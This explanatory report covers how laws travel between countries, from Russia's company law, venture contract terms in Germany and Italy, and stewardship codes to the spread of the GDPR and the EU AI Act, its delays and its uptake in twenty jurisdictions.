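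Poor courts in the 1980s cannot have caused bad copying in the 1850s, so strict reverse causation is not a problem. A more serious concern is that something else, such as able officials and many trained lawyers, may explain both the careful adaptation and the good courts. Berkowitz and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no data on how well each country's institutions worked before the foreign law arrived.

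OECD membership complicates the result further. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were members at the beginning of 1994, while 18 of the other 21 were, so few cases help separate the two effects. Good institutions probably also helped countries to join. Adjusting for membership may therefore make the estimated harm from bad copying too small.

### Copying the form without the function

The statutes of the 28 unreceptive countries protected shareholders about as well as those of the receptive countries (2.89 against 3.27 on an index of shareholder rights) and creditors perhaps slightly better (2.58 against 1.91). Neither difference was statistically significant. But the unreceptive countries lacked courts and officials who could make the laws work.

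One reason a copied law may not work is what the development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call isomorphic mimicry. Some harmless snakes have evolved to look like venomous ones, which protects them from predators. In the same way, a government can gain the approval of lenders and donors by setting up an anti-corruption agency or passing a model procurement law, even if it cannot catch corrupt officials or run a fair tender.

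A copied law can fail to work for a long time because outsiders find it much easier to check whether a law exists than whether it works. A minister can pass a law within a year and take the credit, while training people to enforce it may take ten years and benefit a successor. A new enforcement agency may also do harm if it gets more work than its staff can handle, because they learn to ignore the rules. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting with a problem that local officials want to solve, trying small changes and keeping those that help.

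Their theory is easy to overuse. A government that copies a law and fails to enforce it may have wanted only the appearance of reform, or it may have tried to enforce the law and lost to stronger opponents. The statutes look the same in both cases. The theory also does not fit most of the 28 countries very well, since colonial rulers imposed foreign law on many of them.

#### Russia's company law

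Two American law professors, Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman, helped to draft Russia's 1995 law on joint-stock companies. They knew that Russian courts were weak, so they tried to write a law that would mostly enforce itself through shareholder voting, rather than simply copy American law, which relies on expert judges to decide whether directors have treated shareholders fairly.

For example, large companies had to elect directors by cumulative voting, in which shareholders can give all their votes to one candidate. If a board has $n$ seats, any group with more than

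$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

of the votes can be sure of electing one director. On a board of nine, just over 10 per cent is enough, so small shareholders could put someone on the board to watch the managers. The largest deals needed a three-quarters vote of the shareholders, and for some deals in which insiders had a personal interest, only the other shareholders could vote.

Berkowitz and colleagues describe Russia's company law as the most sophisticated in the former Soviet region, but say that companies systematically violated shareholders' rights. In 2000, Black and Kraakman wrote an account of the failure with their Russian colleague Anna Tarassova. The people who controlled the big oil companies made subsidiaries sell them oil cheaply, which moved the profits out of the other shareholders' reach. In 1999 the oil company Yukos wanted its subsidiaries to issue huge numbers of new shares, which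 would have made the minority holdings almost worthless. The minority shareholders had enough votes to block this, but a judge ruled that they were acting together illegally and barred them from voting.

This case casts doubt on the idea that careful adaptation makes a borrowed law work, because the drafters had designed this one for Russian conditions. Voting rules depend less on judges than a general duty of fairness does, but somebody still has to decide who may vote. The three authors blamed the speed of privatisation, which they had supported. Russia had handed control of its largest companies to people who could make fortunes by breaking the law and then use the money to influence the courts and block reform.

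## Can contracts and company-governance devices be used abroad unchanged?

Lawyers can copy foreign contracts, and financial regulators can adopt foreign codes of conduct, without new legislation. The effect depends on the local courts and on who owns the companies. Venture capitalists have written American terms into contracts in many countries, but German and Italian courts would probably not fully enforce several of the most important ones. About 20 jurisdictions have adopted Britain's code for institutional investors with its principles almost unchanged, though in most of them it addresses a problem that few companies have.

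### What American venture contracts do

A venture capitalist gives money to a founder who knows far more about the business and decides how to spend it. American investors protect themselves with convertible preferred stock, which carries a liquidation preference. If the company closes or is sold, the investor receives a fixed sum, usually at least the amount invested, before the founder receives anything. The investor can instead convert the preferred stock into ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the proceeds.

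Suppose an investor pays $P$ for a share $q$ of a company that later sells for $S$. In the simplest version, the investor receives

$$\max\{\min(S,P),\; qS\}.$$

In an invented example, an investor with a liquidation preference pays €5 million for 40 per cent of a company. If the company sells for €6 million, the investor takes €5 million and the founder €1 million. With ordinary shares, the investor would get only €2.4 million. Above €12.5 million, 40 per cent of the price is worth more than the preference, so the investor converts to ordinary shares. The preference also removes the founder's incentive to sell the company the day after the investment for the €5 million in its bank account, which would otherwise give the founder €3 million.

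Many American contracts include a redemption right, which lets investors sell their shares back to the company after some years for at least the original price. A struggling start-up rarely has the cash to buy them, so investors mainly use the right to pressure the founder to sell the company.

### Contracts from 23 countries

*How do legal differences and experience affect financial contracts?* (Kaplan, Martel and Strömberg, 2007) compares the contracts for 145 investments in 107 companies outside the United States with 213 American ones. The table shows the percentage of deals that included each term. Anti-dilution protection compensates the investor if the company later sells new shares at a lower price.

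| Term | United States | Other common law | French law | German law | Scandinavian law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible preferred stock | 95 | 67 | 54 | 49 | 38 |
| Preference of at least the sum invested | 97 | 89 | 75 | 61 | 41 |
| Anti-dilution protection | 95 | 89 | 74 | 50 | 26 |
| Redemption right | 72 | 41 | 35 | 30 | 28 |

The link between legal tradition and contract terms in these figures mostly disappeared when the economists also considered who the investors were. They counted how many of six American-style terms each deal contained. Foreign investors who had worked in the United States or alongside American firms used about two more of the six than those who had not, and legal tradition no longer made a statistically significant difference. Investors from more trusting countries used fewer of the terms, the reverse of what Bottazzi and colleagues found in their European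 deals.

Experienced investors found substitutes where local law got in the way. Some combined ordinary shares with a loan instead of using convertible preferred stock. Where a company could not freely buy back its own shares, they replaced the redemption right with a drag-along right, which lets an investor who has found a buyer force the other shareholders to sell too. With a preference, this has much the same effect, because the investor can force a sale and be paid first. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that investors could reproduce most American terms anywhere with enough effort and legal fees.

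The main comparison covers only about 90 deals, however, and its estimates are imprecise enough that being in a common-law country could still add a whole term to the average contract. Also, 22 of the 107 companies avoided the problem by reincorporating in another country, ten of them in the United States, so their contracts are weak evidence of what their home law would have allowed.

### What German and Italian courts would uphold

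Enriques, Nigro and Tröger (2026), in *Can U.S. Venture Capital Contracts Be Transplanted into Europe?*, examined nearly every standard term in an American venture contract under German and Italian company law. For almost all of them, they found that the parties could neither use the term as it stands nor replace it with something equally cheap and reliable. One exception was the tag-along right, which lets investors sell their shares on the same terms if the founder sells. This is probably because the right doesn't force anyone to sell or guarantee anyone a return.

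#### The liquidation preference

Most German legal scholars hold that a share must be a claim on whatever is left after the company has paid its debts, and that only a lender can have a fixed claim. They also think that a company's charter, its public founding document, must tell outsiders what kinds of shares exist, so an investor cannot change those kinds by a later decision. Together, these principles rule out American-style convertible shares. German law does let a charter divide the proceeds unequally when the company formally dissolves, but this exception does not cover a sale, which is how most investors get out.

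German investors therefore put a "higher-of" clause in a separate agreement among the shareholders. The investor gets an agreed amount if the price is low and a proportional share if it is high. On paper the result is the same as in the American contract. But if the buyer in the example pays €6 million to the shareholders in proportion to their holdings, the investor receives €2.4 million and has to claim the other €2.6 million from the founder. If there is a probability $r$ of collecting it, the investor can expect

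$$qS + r(P - qS).$$

With a 70 per cent chance, that comes to €4.22 million instead of €5 million. The founder also knows this and can offer to settle for less. In 2014 a Frankfurt court added to the doubt by holding that a preference on the sale of a company must appear in the charter. Many lawyers regard that ruling as an outlier, but notaries still advise putting the clause in both documents.

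In Italy the obstacle is a rule against the *societas leonina*, or lion's partnership, named after the fable in which the lion takes everything. The Civil Code voids any partnership agreement that excludes a partner from all profits or all losses, and courts apply this rule to companies as well. Scholars have extended it to "giraffe" agreements, which put the returns so high up that only one shareholder can reach them. If the company in the example sold for €5 million or less, the founder would get nothing and could ask a court to strike down the preference. Some Italian contracts promise the founder a symbolic share to avoid this, but Enriques and colleagues doubt that a judge would accept it.

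#### Forcing a sale

Redemption rights work even less well abroad. German start-ups usually take the form of a GmbH, a private limited company that can generally buy back its shares only out of spare profits and reserves. A loss-making company has none, so it would have to reduce its capital, which requires a shareholder vote. The usual Italian form, the SRL, is not allowed to buy back its own shares at all. Some German charters instead let the investor return the shares for one euro. This removes a failed investment from the investor's books, but it puts no pressure on the founder, who would gladly take back valuable shares at that price.

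The substitute that Kaplan and colleagues describe, a drag-along right combined with a preference, is also vulnerable. They reason that it works even if the investor takes most or all of the proceeds, but German and Italian courts are likely to question that outcome. German judges can examine whether a forced sale served the company and whether the price was fair. Italian courts accept a drag-along clause only if it guarantees the other shareholders a minimum price, based on what they would get by withdrawing from the company.

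Few of these restrictions appear in the statutes. Italy in 2003 and Germany in 2008 reformed their company law to give businesses more freedom, but scholars kept deriving limits from general ideas such as good faith and the nature of a share, and judges and notaries mostly follow the scholars. A notary can refuse to approve a charter, so the restrictions take effect long before anyone sues. Legal culture clearly shapes what the law does here, as lawyers in these civil-law countries read the text less literally than businesses would like.

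### How both findings can be right

Kaplan and colleagues recorded what the parties wrote, while Enriques and colleagues estimated what a court would enforce. A clause that a judge would strike down can still appear in a contract and influence how people behave. It loses value when the founder takes legal advice and realises that the investor would rather settle than test the clause in court. American founders also use lawsuits to get more money out of such sales, so the countries differ in degree.

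The studies also define substitutes differently. Kaplan and colleagues treat two contracts as equivalent if they give the investor the same rights under different names. Enriques and colleagues require the substitute to cost no more and be just as easy to enforce. The higher-of clause meets the first definition but not the second.

The two samples also overlap little. The 107 companies include ten from Germany and none from Italy, and 20 of the 32 companies in the German-law group were Swiss. None of the ten German companies moved its legal home abroad. In *Mandatory Corporate Law as an Obstacle to Venture Capital Contracting in Europe*, Enriques, Nigro and Tröger (2025) consider such a move too expensive for most young German and Italian firms that intend to operate at home.

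The legal study is also limited because very few of these clauses have come before a public court. Investors and founders usually settle or go to private arbitration, so the three lawyers had to predict rulings from related cases, majority opinion among scholars, and the guidelines that Italian notaries publish. Other experts consider the same law more permissive. Thilo Kuntz argued in 2016 that German company law leaves room for the American terms, and Paolo Giudici and colleagues concluded from a study of Italian start-ups that the parties could still design effective arrangements. Neither study has the data for the best test, which would compare what investors collected when companies sold for disappointing prices in Germany, Italy and the United States with what their contracts promised.

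### Did American terms keep investors in business?

Kaplan and colleagues also checked which of the lead investment firms in their sample were still independent in August 2006. The failures here are investment firms, not start-ups, and include firms that another company had acquired.

| Use of convertible preferred stock | Investment firms | Failed or acquired |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 38 | 3 (8%) |
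| Sometimes | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Never | 31 | 17 (55%) |

The gap is huge, but the firms chose their own contracts, and good investors may choose better contracts as well as better companies. Suppose that contracts make no difference at all, that skilled firms fail 5 per cent of the time and that unskilled firms fail 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the firms using preferred stock are skilled, and only 10 per cent of the others are, the failure rates will be

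$$0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 60 \approx 8\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.10 \times 5 + 0.90 \times 60 \approx 55\%.$$

Selection alone could therefore produce the whole gap, but only if skill affects failure very strongly and is closely correlated with the choice of contract. The economists' adjustments suggest that selection explains part of the gap. After they controlled for each firm's size, age and American experience, the estimated difference in failure rates fell from about 45 percentage points to between 26 and 35. They could not measure skill directly, and they say they have not proved causation.

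Timing may also matter, because more than four-fifths of the investments date from 1999 to 2001, just before or during the collapse in technology shares, when protection against losses was unusually valuable. One investor told one of the researchers in 2000 that he did not think the contract terms mattered. By early 2002 he wanted to force the sale of several companies but could not, and a year later he was out of business. Investors might have given up some potential gains in exchange for this protection, in which case the American terms would look worse in a boom. The researchers looked for such a trade-off in company valuations and ownership shares and found no sign of it.

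The sample is not random either, since the contracts came from investors the economists knew and from one institution that had invested in venture funds. The result is good evidence that American terms were associated with survival, but weaker evidence that a German or Italian investor would be safer by copying them. If local courts will not enforce the terms, that investor pays the legal fees and gets only part of the protection.

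### Stewardship codes in companies with a controlling owner

Pension funds, insurers and other institutional investors together hold most of the shares in most listed British companies. Each holds only a small stake, so it gains little from monitoring the managers. Critics blamed the investors' passivity for some of the recklessness before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 Britain issued the first stewardship code, whose seven principles ask institutional investors to monitor companies, intervene when things go wrong, cooperate with one another and disclose how they vote. The code is soft law, a term for guidelines and voluntary commitments that no court enforces.

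Other countries closely copied the seven principles of Britain's Stewardship Code. Puchniak and Lim (2020) found that about four-fifths of the codes outside Britain contained all seven, and that none contained fewer than four. By then Britain had replaced the seven principles with a new code.

Puchniak, in *The False Hope of Stewardship in the Context of Controlling Shareholders*, argues that copies of Britain's stewardship code rest on the false assumption that institutional investors together hold enough shares to control companies. Outside Britain and the United States, most listed companies have a controlling shareholder, such as a family, the state or another company, and institutional investors are a minority. If 20 institutions each hold 3 per cent of a British company, they can win any ordinary vote by cooperating, and a code might encourage them to do so. If a family owns 55 per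 cent of a company in Singapore or Malaysia, it can outvote the institutions however well they cooperate.

The main danger is different as well. A controlling family already watches the managers closely, but it may use its power to enrich itself at everyone else's expense, as the owners of the Russian oil companies did. In *Can a Global Legal Misfit Be Fixed?*, a chapter in *Global Shareholder Stewardship*, Lim and Puchniak (2022) therefore call British-style stewardship a "global legal misfit" in such markets.

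Puchniak argues that the codes were copied because governments and institutional investors found other uses for them. In Singapore, where the state controls several of the largest listed companies, he and Samantha Tang argue that the code signals good governance to foreign investors while leaving state and family control unchanged. This resembles the isomorphic mimicry that Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe in poorer countries, except that Singapore's institutions work well. Japan, where controlling owners are less common, adopted its code in 2014 as part of a plan for economic growth. The British hoped that investors would restrain managers who took too many risks, while the Japanese government wanted investors to push cautious managers to earn higher returns.

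Weak results abroad may have causes other than a poor fit with local ownership, since an official British review in 2018 judged the original code "not effective in practice" even at home. The copies can also have some effect. South Korea's National Pension Service adopted the Korean code in 2018 and voted the next year against keeping the chairman of Korean Air, the head of its controlling family, on the board. The fund held about 12 per cent of the shares, and its vote helped to remove him only because the company required an unusually high two-thirds majority and he received 64 per cent. Because the fund is a public body, critics worried that the government could use it to put pressure on private companies.

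Minority investors also have real power where rules bar a controlling owner from voting on deals in which they have a personal interest. Stock-exchange rules in Hong Kong and Singapore do this for many large transactions. A code written for those markets could focus on these votes, though there was little reason to single them out in the British principles.

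## Why did European data-protection law spread, and should the AI Act do the same?

European data-protection law spread mainly because governments copied it, although some large companies also applied parts of it to all their customers. The AI Act is less likely to spread this way. Companies can limit much of the required paperwork to their European customers, and most of the technical standards that would make the Act's requirements precise are unfinished. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models may be an exception, because a developer usually tests a model once for the whole world.

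### The Brussels Effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad through the attraction of the European market. The effect is de facto when companies apply an EU rule to their customers everywhere, and de jure when foreign governments write similar rules into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that has already paid to meet the EU rule may lobby its own government to impose it on competitors.

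Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, sets out Bradford's five conditions for EU rules to spread abroad. The EU market must be worth entering, and the EU must be able to write and enforce detailed rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a company that meets them also satisfies other governments. The target must be inelastic, meaning buyers and sellers cannot easily escape the rules. Europeans will go on buying phones in Europe, while investors can quickly move money abroad. Finally, the product must be non-divisible, meaning it costs too much to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

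A small calculation shows how these conditions interact. Let $E$ be a company's yearly profit in the EU before compliance, $C$ the cost of complying there, $D$ the cost of keeping a separate version for the rest of the world, and $K$ the cost of selling the European version everywhere. The company stays in Europe if

$$E - C > \min(D, K),$$

and it then applies the EU rule everywhere if $K$ is smaller than $D$.

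Suppose a company that sells recruitment software earns €10 million in the EU and spends €3 million on compliance (all figures are invented). If an EU rule changes how the software works, the company will sell the European version everywhere, because that costs €1 million a year while running two versions might cost €4 million. If the rule only requires a technical file and a notice to job applicants, the company will limit these to Europe, which might cost €100,000. The same company can apply one EU rule worldwide and another only in Europe. If it earned only €3.5 million in the EU, it would stop selling there under the rule that changes the software.

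### How data-protection law spread

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, controls how organisations use information about identifiable people. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use this information, and people can ask for a copy of what it holds about them or ask for it to be deleted. Foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU must also comply.

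More than 160 countries now have a data-privacy law. The GDPR cannot have caused most of them, because about 120 countries already had one by 2017. Earlier models include the OECD's 1980 guidelines, the Council of Europe's 1981 convention and the EU's 1995 directive, which the GDPR replaced. The GDPR mainly influenced the content of these laws, as governments revised old ones or drafted new ones.

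The privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, says people use "Brussels Effect" for four things: EU laws applying directly to foreign companies, foreign legislatures copying EU laws, companies adopting EU rules voluntarily, and international agreements and technical standards taking up EU policy. He attributes the GDPR's spread mainly to legislatures rather than to the market forces that Bradford emphasises. Companies also played some part. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, cites Apple and Google as companies that adopted GDPR standards worldwide, and thinks it helped that internet data flows are hard to separate by country.

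Governments also had a practical reason to copy the GDPR, which restricts sending personal data out of the EU. If the European Commission decides that a country protects data adequately, European companies can send data there freely. Otherwise they need extra safeguards, usually standard contract clauses.

But these adequacy decisions explain only part of the spread. The Commission has made them for fewer than 20 countries and territories, so most governments that passed a privacy law never received one. In 2023 it made one for the United States, covering only companies that join a special scheme, although the country has no comprehensive federal privacy law. India has a comprehensive law but no adequacy decision. Japan got its decision in 2019 after adopting extra rules that protect only data from the EU. A government can therefore do what the recruitment company did and apply the European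 standard only to European data.

### India's law and Brazil's enforcement

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 uses much of the GDPR's language. Consent must be free, specific and informed, and some organisations must appoint a data protection officer and assess the impact of their data processing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) treats consent, "legitimate uses", "significant data fiduciaries" and transfers abroad as the Act's main parts.

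Several terms in India's data-protection Act work differently from their counterparts in the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a company can process personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interests" if people's rights do not outweigh them. India's "legitimate uses" are a fixed list, with items such as medical emergencies and state benefits, so a company cannot rely on weighing its own interests against people's rights. The Indian government decides which organisations count as "significant" and take on heavier duties. Data can go to any country that the government has not restricted, whereas the GDPR restricts transfers by default and lifts the restriction for approved countries. The government can also exempt state bodies from the Act, and it appoints the members of the board that enforces it. A European lawyer would recognise many of the terms but could easily misjudge how the Act divides power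 between the government, companies and individuals.

Much less evidence exists on whether governments enforce the laws they copied. Brazil's data-protection law took effect in 2020 and allows fines of up to 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil. The regulator issued its first fine in July 2023, of 14,400 reais (about $3,000), to a tiny company that had offered lists of voters' WhatsApp contacts. A year later it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' data, and lifted the order about two months afterwards, when Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier to object. So a new regulator with few staff can affect a very large company, at least occasionally, but the number of countries with privacy laws does not measure how often this happens.

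### How the AI Act works

The AI Act mostly regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, are legal but come with many duties. For chatbots and systems that generate images or text, the main duty is to disclose that they are AI. The Act adds no duties for most other systems.

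The high-risk rules follow the EU's method for regulating product safety, which also covers toys and lifts. Before selling software that ranks job applicants, a provider has to assess the risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and make sure a person can oversee the system. The provider then checks the software against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that EU law requires on many products, and registers the software in an EU database. It has to keep monitoring the software after the sale. If the AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, an independent testing organisation often has to check it too.

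The Act's requirements are vague. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard, because it leaves the judgement until later. The EU relies on technical bodies to make the requirements more specific by writing "harmonised standards", which, despite their name, are closer to what Kaplow calls rules. The law presumes that a company following them complies with the matching requirements. Without them, every company has to guess what a regulator will accept, and Kaplow's argument implies that this gets expensive when thousands of companies face the same question.

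General-purpose models have separate duties, because nobody can say in advance what people will use them for. Developers have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet the duties, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following harmonised standards does.

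A country that copied the text of the Act would get the list of risky uses, the definitions and the duties, but not the European standards bodies, the testing organisations, the national authorities that inspect products, or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The high-risk rules are the hardest to transfer. The bans and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI are probably the easiest, because an ordinary court or consumer regulator could apply them.

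### Delays to the Act

The EU itself has had trouble producing standards for the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared that month, and the rest are still in preparation. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

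In July 2026 the EU therefore amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden of compliance to delays in standards and in national arrangements for supervision and testing. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
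|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight banned practices | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent | New |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
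| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

As of December 2026, the AI Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models are in force, but the high-risk rules, which make up most of the Act's detail, are not.

The omnibus also changed some of the Act's content. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), AI that merely assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component, and companies must support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems,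 and that the EU has only postponed the problem. She may be right, but the official explanation is that standards are missing, which would call for a different remedy. In that case, the same requirements could become manageable once companies know how to meet them.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the EU's institutions were still negotiating them in August 2026. Countries that copied the GDPR may soon have a version that the EU no longer uses.

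### The 2022 forecast

Before the EU had settled the text of the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of it, but not all, would spread both de facto and de jure. They thought a de facto effect was particularly likely for medical devices, some legal technology and some software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which companies tend to build for one country.

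Their reasoning depended on how early in development a company would have to split a product into compliant and non-compliant versions. If compliance changes a basic feature early on, the company has to maintain two products from then on, and selling the compliant one everywhere may be cheaper. They expected this to apply to the requirements on risk management, accuracy, cybersecurity, record-keeping and transparency.

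Nobody can yet say whether they were right about high-risk systems, because those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Their assumption that the EU has a high capacity to regulate looks weaker after two missed deadlines for standards. They also noted that lawmakers might add requirements for general-purpose models, which the Commission's original proposal did not specifically cover, and thought companies might build EU requirements into such models from the start. The requirements for these models now seem the part of the Act most likely to affect products outside Europe.

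### Can companies comply only in Europe?

Later writers have been more sceptical that companies will apply the AI Act worldwide. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument that Christoph made in 2026. To meet the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect, store and process data, and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. Under the AI Act, they can use the same trained model, which is the expensive part, in every country and change only the documentation. They can give European customers the full set of risk assessments and disclosures, and everyone else the legal minimum, at little extra cost.

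This contradicts Siegmann and Anderljung on record-keeping and transparency, where Christoph's argument seems stronger because a provider can easily withhold a document. It is weaker for other high-risk requirements. If a provider has to replace biased training data or redesign the screen so that a recruiter can overrule the ranking, the European version is a different product. Almada mentions separate products more briefly, as one reason companies that might have lobbied for EU-style rules could lobby against them instead.

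Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models. Reducing their risks may require changing the models themselves, so EU requirements could shape practice everywhere if the EU specifies them early enough. Iradukunda had gone further in 2025, arguing that all the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so on this view the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

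The reply is convincing about testing and safeguards. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, it has little reason to train a less restricted version for Canada. But several large developers had published their own safety policies before the code existed. If the code mostly describes what they were already doing, identical safeguards worldwide are not evidence of a Brussels Effect. And if a developer reports its test results only to the AI Office, other governments benefit from the safeguards but can't check them.

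Companies can also stay out of the code or the market. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, although the Act still applies to it. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could handle both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation. This corresponds to leaving Europe in the calculation above, and a company that leaves can't produce a Brussels Effect.

### What AI companies' privacy policies contain

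*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on actual practice. It compares successive versions of privacy policies sentence by sentence, drawing on 74 versions and 115 related documents from 11 language-model providers in five countries, up to August 2025.

The GDPR's vocabulary has spread widely among AI providers. Five of them, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, named a "data controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides how to use the data. Several replaced "personal information" with the GDPR's "personal data". Pressure from regulators also seemed to matter. OpenAI explained its legal basis for using data, and how it trained its models, a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Such changes tended to follow cases against a particular company and rarely happened across the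 whole industry at once.

But the same documents also contain many regional differences. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic has a section for Brazil, and Meta has separate terms for Britain and Brazil. In February 2025 xAI moved European privacy rights from its main policy to an addendum. Companies can evidently handle much of GDPR compliance market by market, so Christoph's contrast between data protection and AI is less sharp than it first appears.

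Only one of the 11 providers, the French company Mistral, mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that the Act has had little influence so far. This is weak evidence, though, because the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the month the data end, and privacy policies don't usually cover safety tests or technical documentation. The study also covers only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did.

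Similar wording can also come from copying rather than regulation. xAI and Alibaba used clauses about user feedback that closely resemble an earlier one from Anthropic, probably because their lawyers started from a competitor's text. American contract lawyers work in much the same way. A GDPR term could reach a Chinese company through such copying even if nobody there had read the GDPR.

### Whether other countries should copy it

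Crum does not think the EU needs to set the world's rules for AI. He prefers experimentalist governance, in which countries that face the same uncertain problem try different approaches, watch one another's results and copy selectively. He argues that privacy law could build on rules from before the internet, whereas the risks of AI are much less well understood and the AI Act is procedural and open-ended. The omnibus supports his view, because the EU revised the Act before most of its high-risk rules applied.

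Another reason for caution is that the Act's form reflects the limits of the EU's legal powers. The EU can harmonise rules for products in its single market, but it has much less authority to legislate directly on fundamental rights. Almada and Radu argue that lawmakers therefore used product-safety law to protect rights, and that the result protects them poorly. A national parliament usually has no such limit. If it wants to stop discrimination in hiring, it can change its discrimination law, and it has little reason to copy a certification procedure designed for products such as lifts.

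Almada adds that many countries lack the technical and legal staff to apply the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. He thinks shared definitions and technical standards help regulators understand one another and learn from one another's mistakes. But if every country relies on the same concepts, a change in the technology could make all their laws obsolete at once.

For general-purpose models, a small country might do better to accept test results prepared for the EU than to copy the EU's law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country is worth €2 million a year to a developer. If its government requires its own version of the European tests, at a cost of €3 million, the developer will withhold the model. If the government accepts the EU results, the cost might be €100,000, and people there get the model with the same safeguards. The country would then depend on the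 AI Office to check the results properly, and the Office has had the power to fine these developers for only four months.

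## Have other countries copied the EU AI Act, and does legal tradition predict their choices?

Few countries have copied the AI Act closely, though many have borrowed parts of it, most often its singling out of high-risk uses. South Korea and Vietnam have passed comprehensive laws with recognisable features of the EU law. Brazil's bill is waiting in the lower house of its Congress, Canada's bill lapsed in 2025, and Japan chose a law with no penalties. Legal tradition predicts these choices badly. Japan and South Korea both have civil law of largely German descent but chose differently from each other, as did Britain and California, which share the common law. Industrial policy and officials' ability to get companies to comply without a statute seem to explain more, but there are too few cases to establish the cause.

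### How Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions

The most detailed comparison is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers 19 countries and the EU. They call these "middle powers", meaning places that matter in the AI market but where no company has trained a frontier model, with the frontier set at $10^{26}$ computing operations. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral and Cohere build smaller general-purpose models there. The sample includes Britain, Japan, Kenya and Peru. Schwab and colleagues deliberately left out the United States and China, and Vietnam is not in the sample either.

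Schwab and colleagues recorded what each section of a country's AI documents requires, of whom, and with what legal force, whereas lists of AI laws usually record which documents a country has. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test models or check claims about them, prohibitions and the monitoring that goes with them, and duties to report serious incidents.

A document could qualify by defining general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or by containing rules that respond to the particular risks of such models. Rules about losing control of an AI system, or about AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, counted automatically. Five researchers read the original texts in June and July 2026 and did not accept summaries or news reports as sources. A language model proposed much of the coding, and the researchers checked it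 against the texts.

The team also recorded a "confirmed absence" when a researcher found nothing on a subject after searching a country's statutes, ministries and regulators, and an outside expert knew of nothing either. This distinguishes countries that have no rule from countries nobody has searched. In total, the team recorded 101 documents, 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. South Africa had no provisions, and its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

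### Agreement in form but not in force

About three-quarters of the jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. The other 18 jurisdictions have 41 in total, and ten of them have none of their own. Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries agree on the form of regulation but not on its legal force.

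Only five of the 20 binding documents define general-purpose AI or something like it, compared with nearly half of the guidelines and strategies. Definitions matter most where a company can be punished for misjudging what a rule covers. But many of the binding rules are criminal or electoral laws against certain uses, such as fake campaign videos, and a court can apply those without deciding what a general-purpose model is.

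Legislators who use a training-compute threshold set it at different levels. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and the model must also be state of the art and capable of serious harm. A model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not be subject to the Korean duties.

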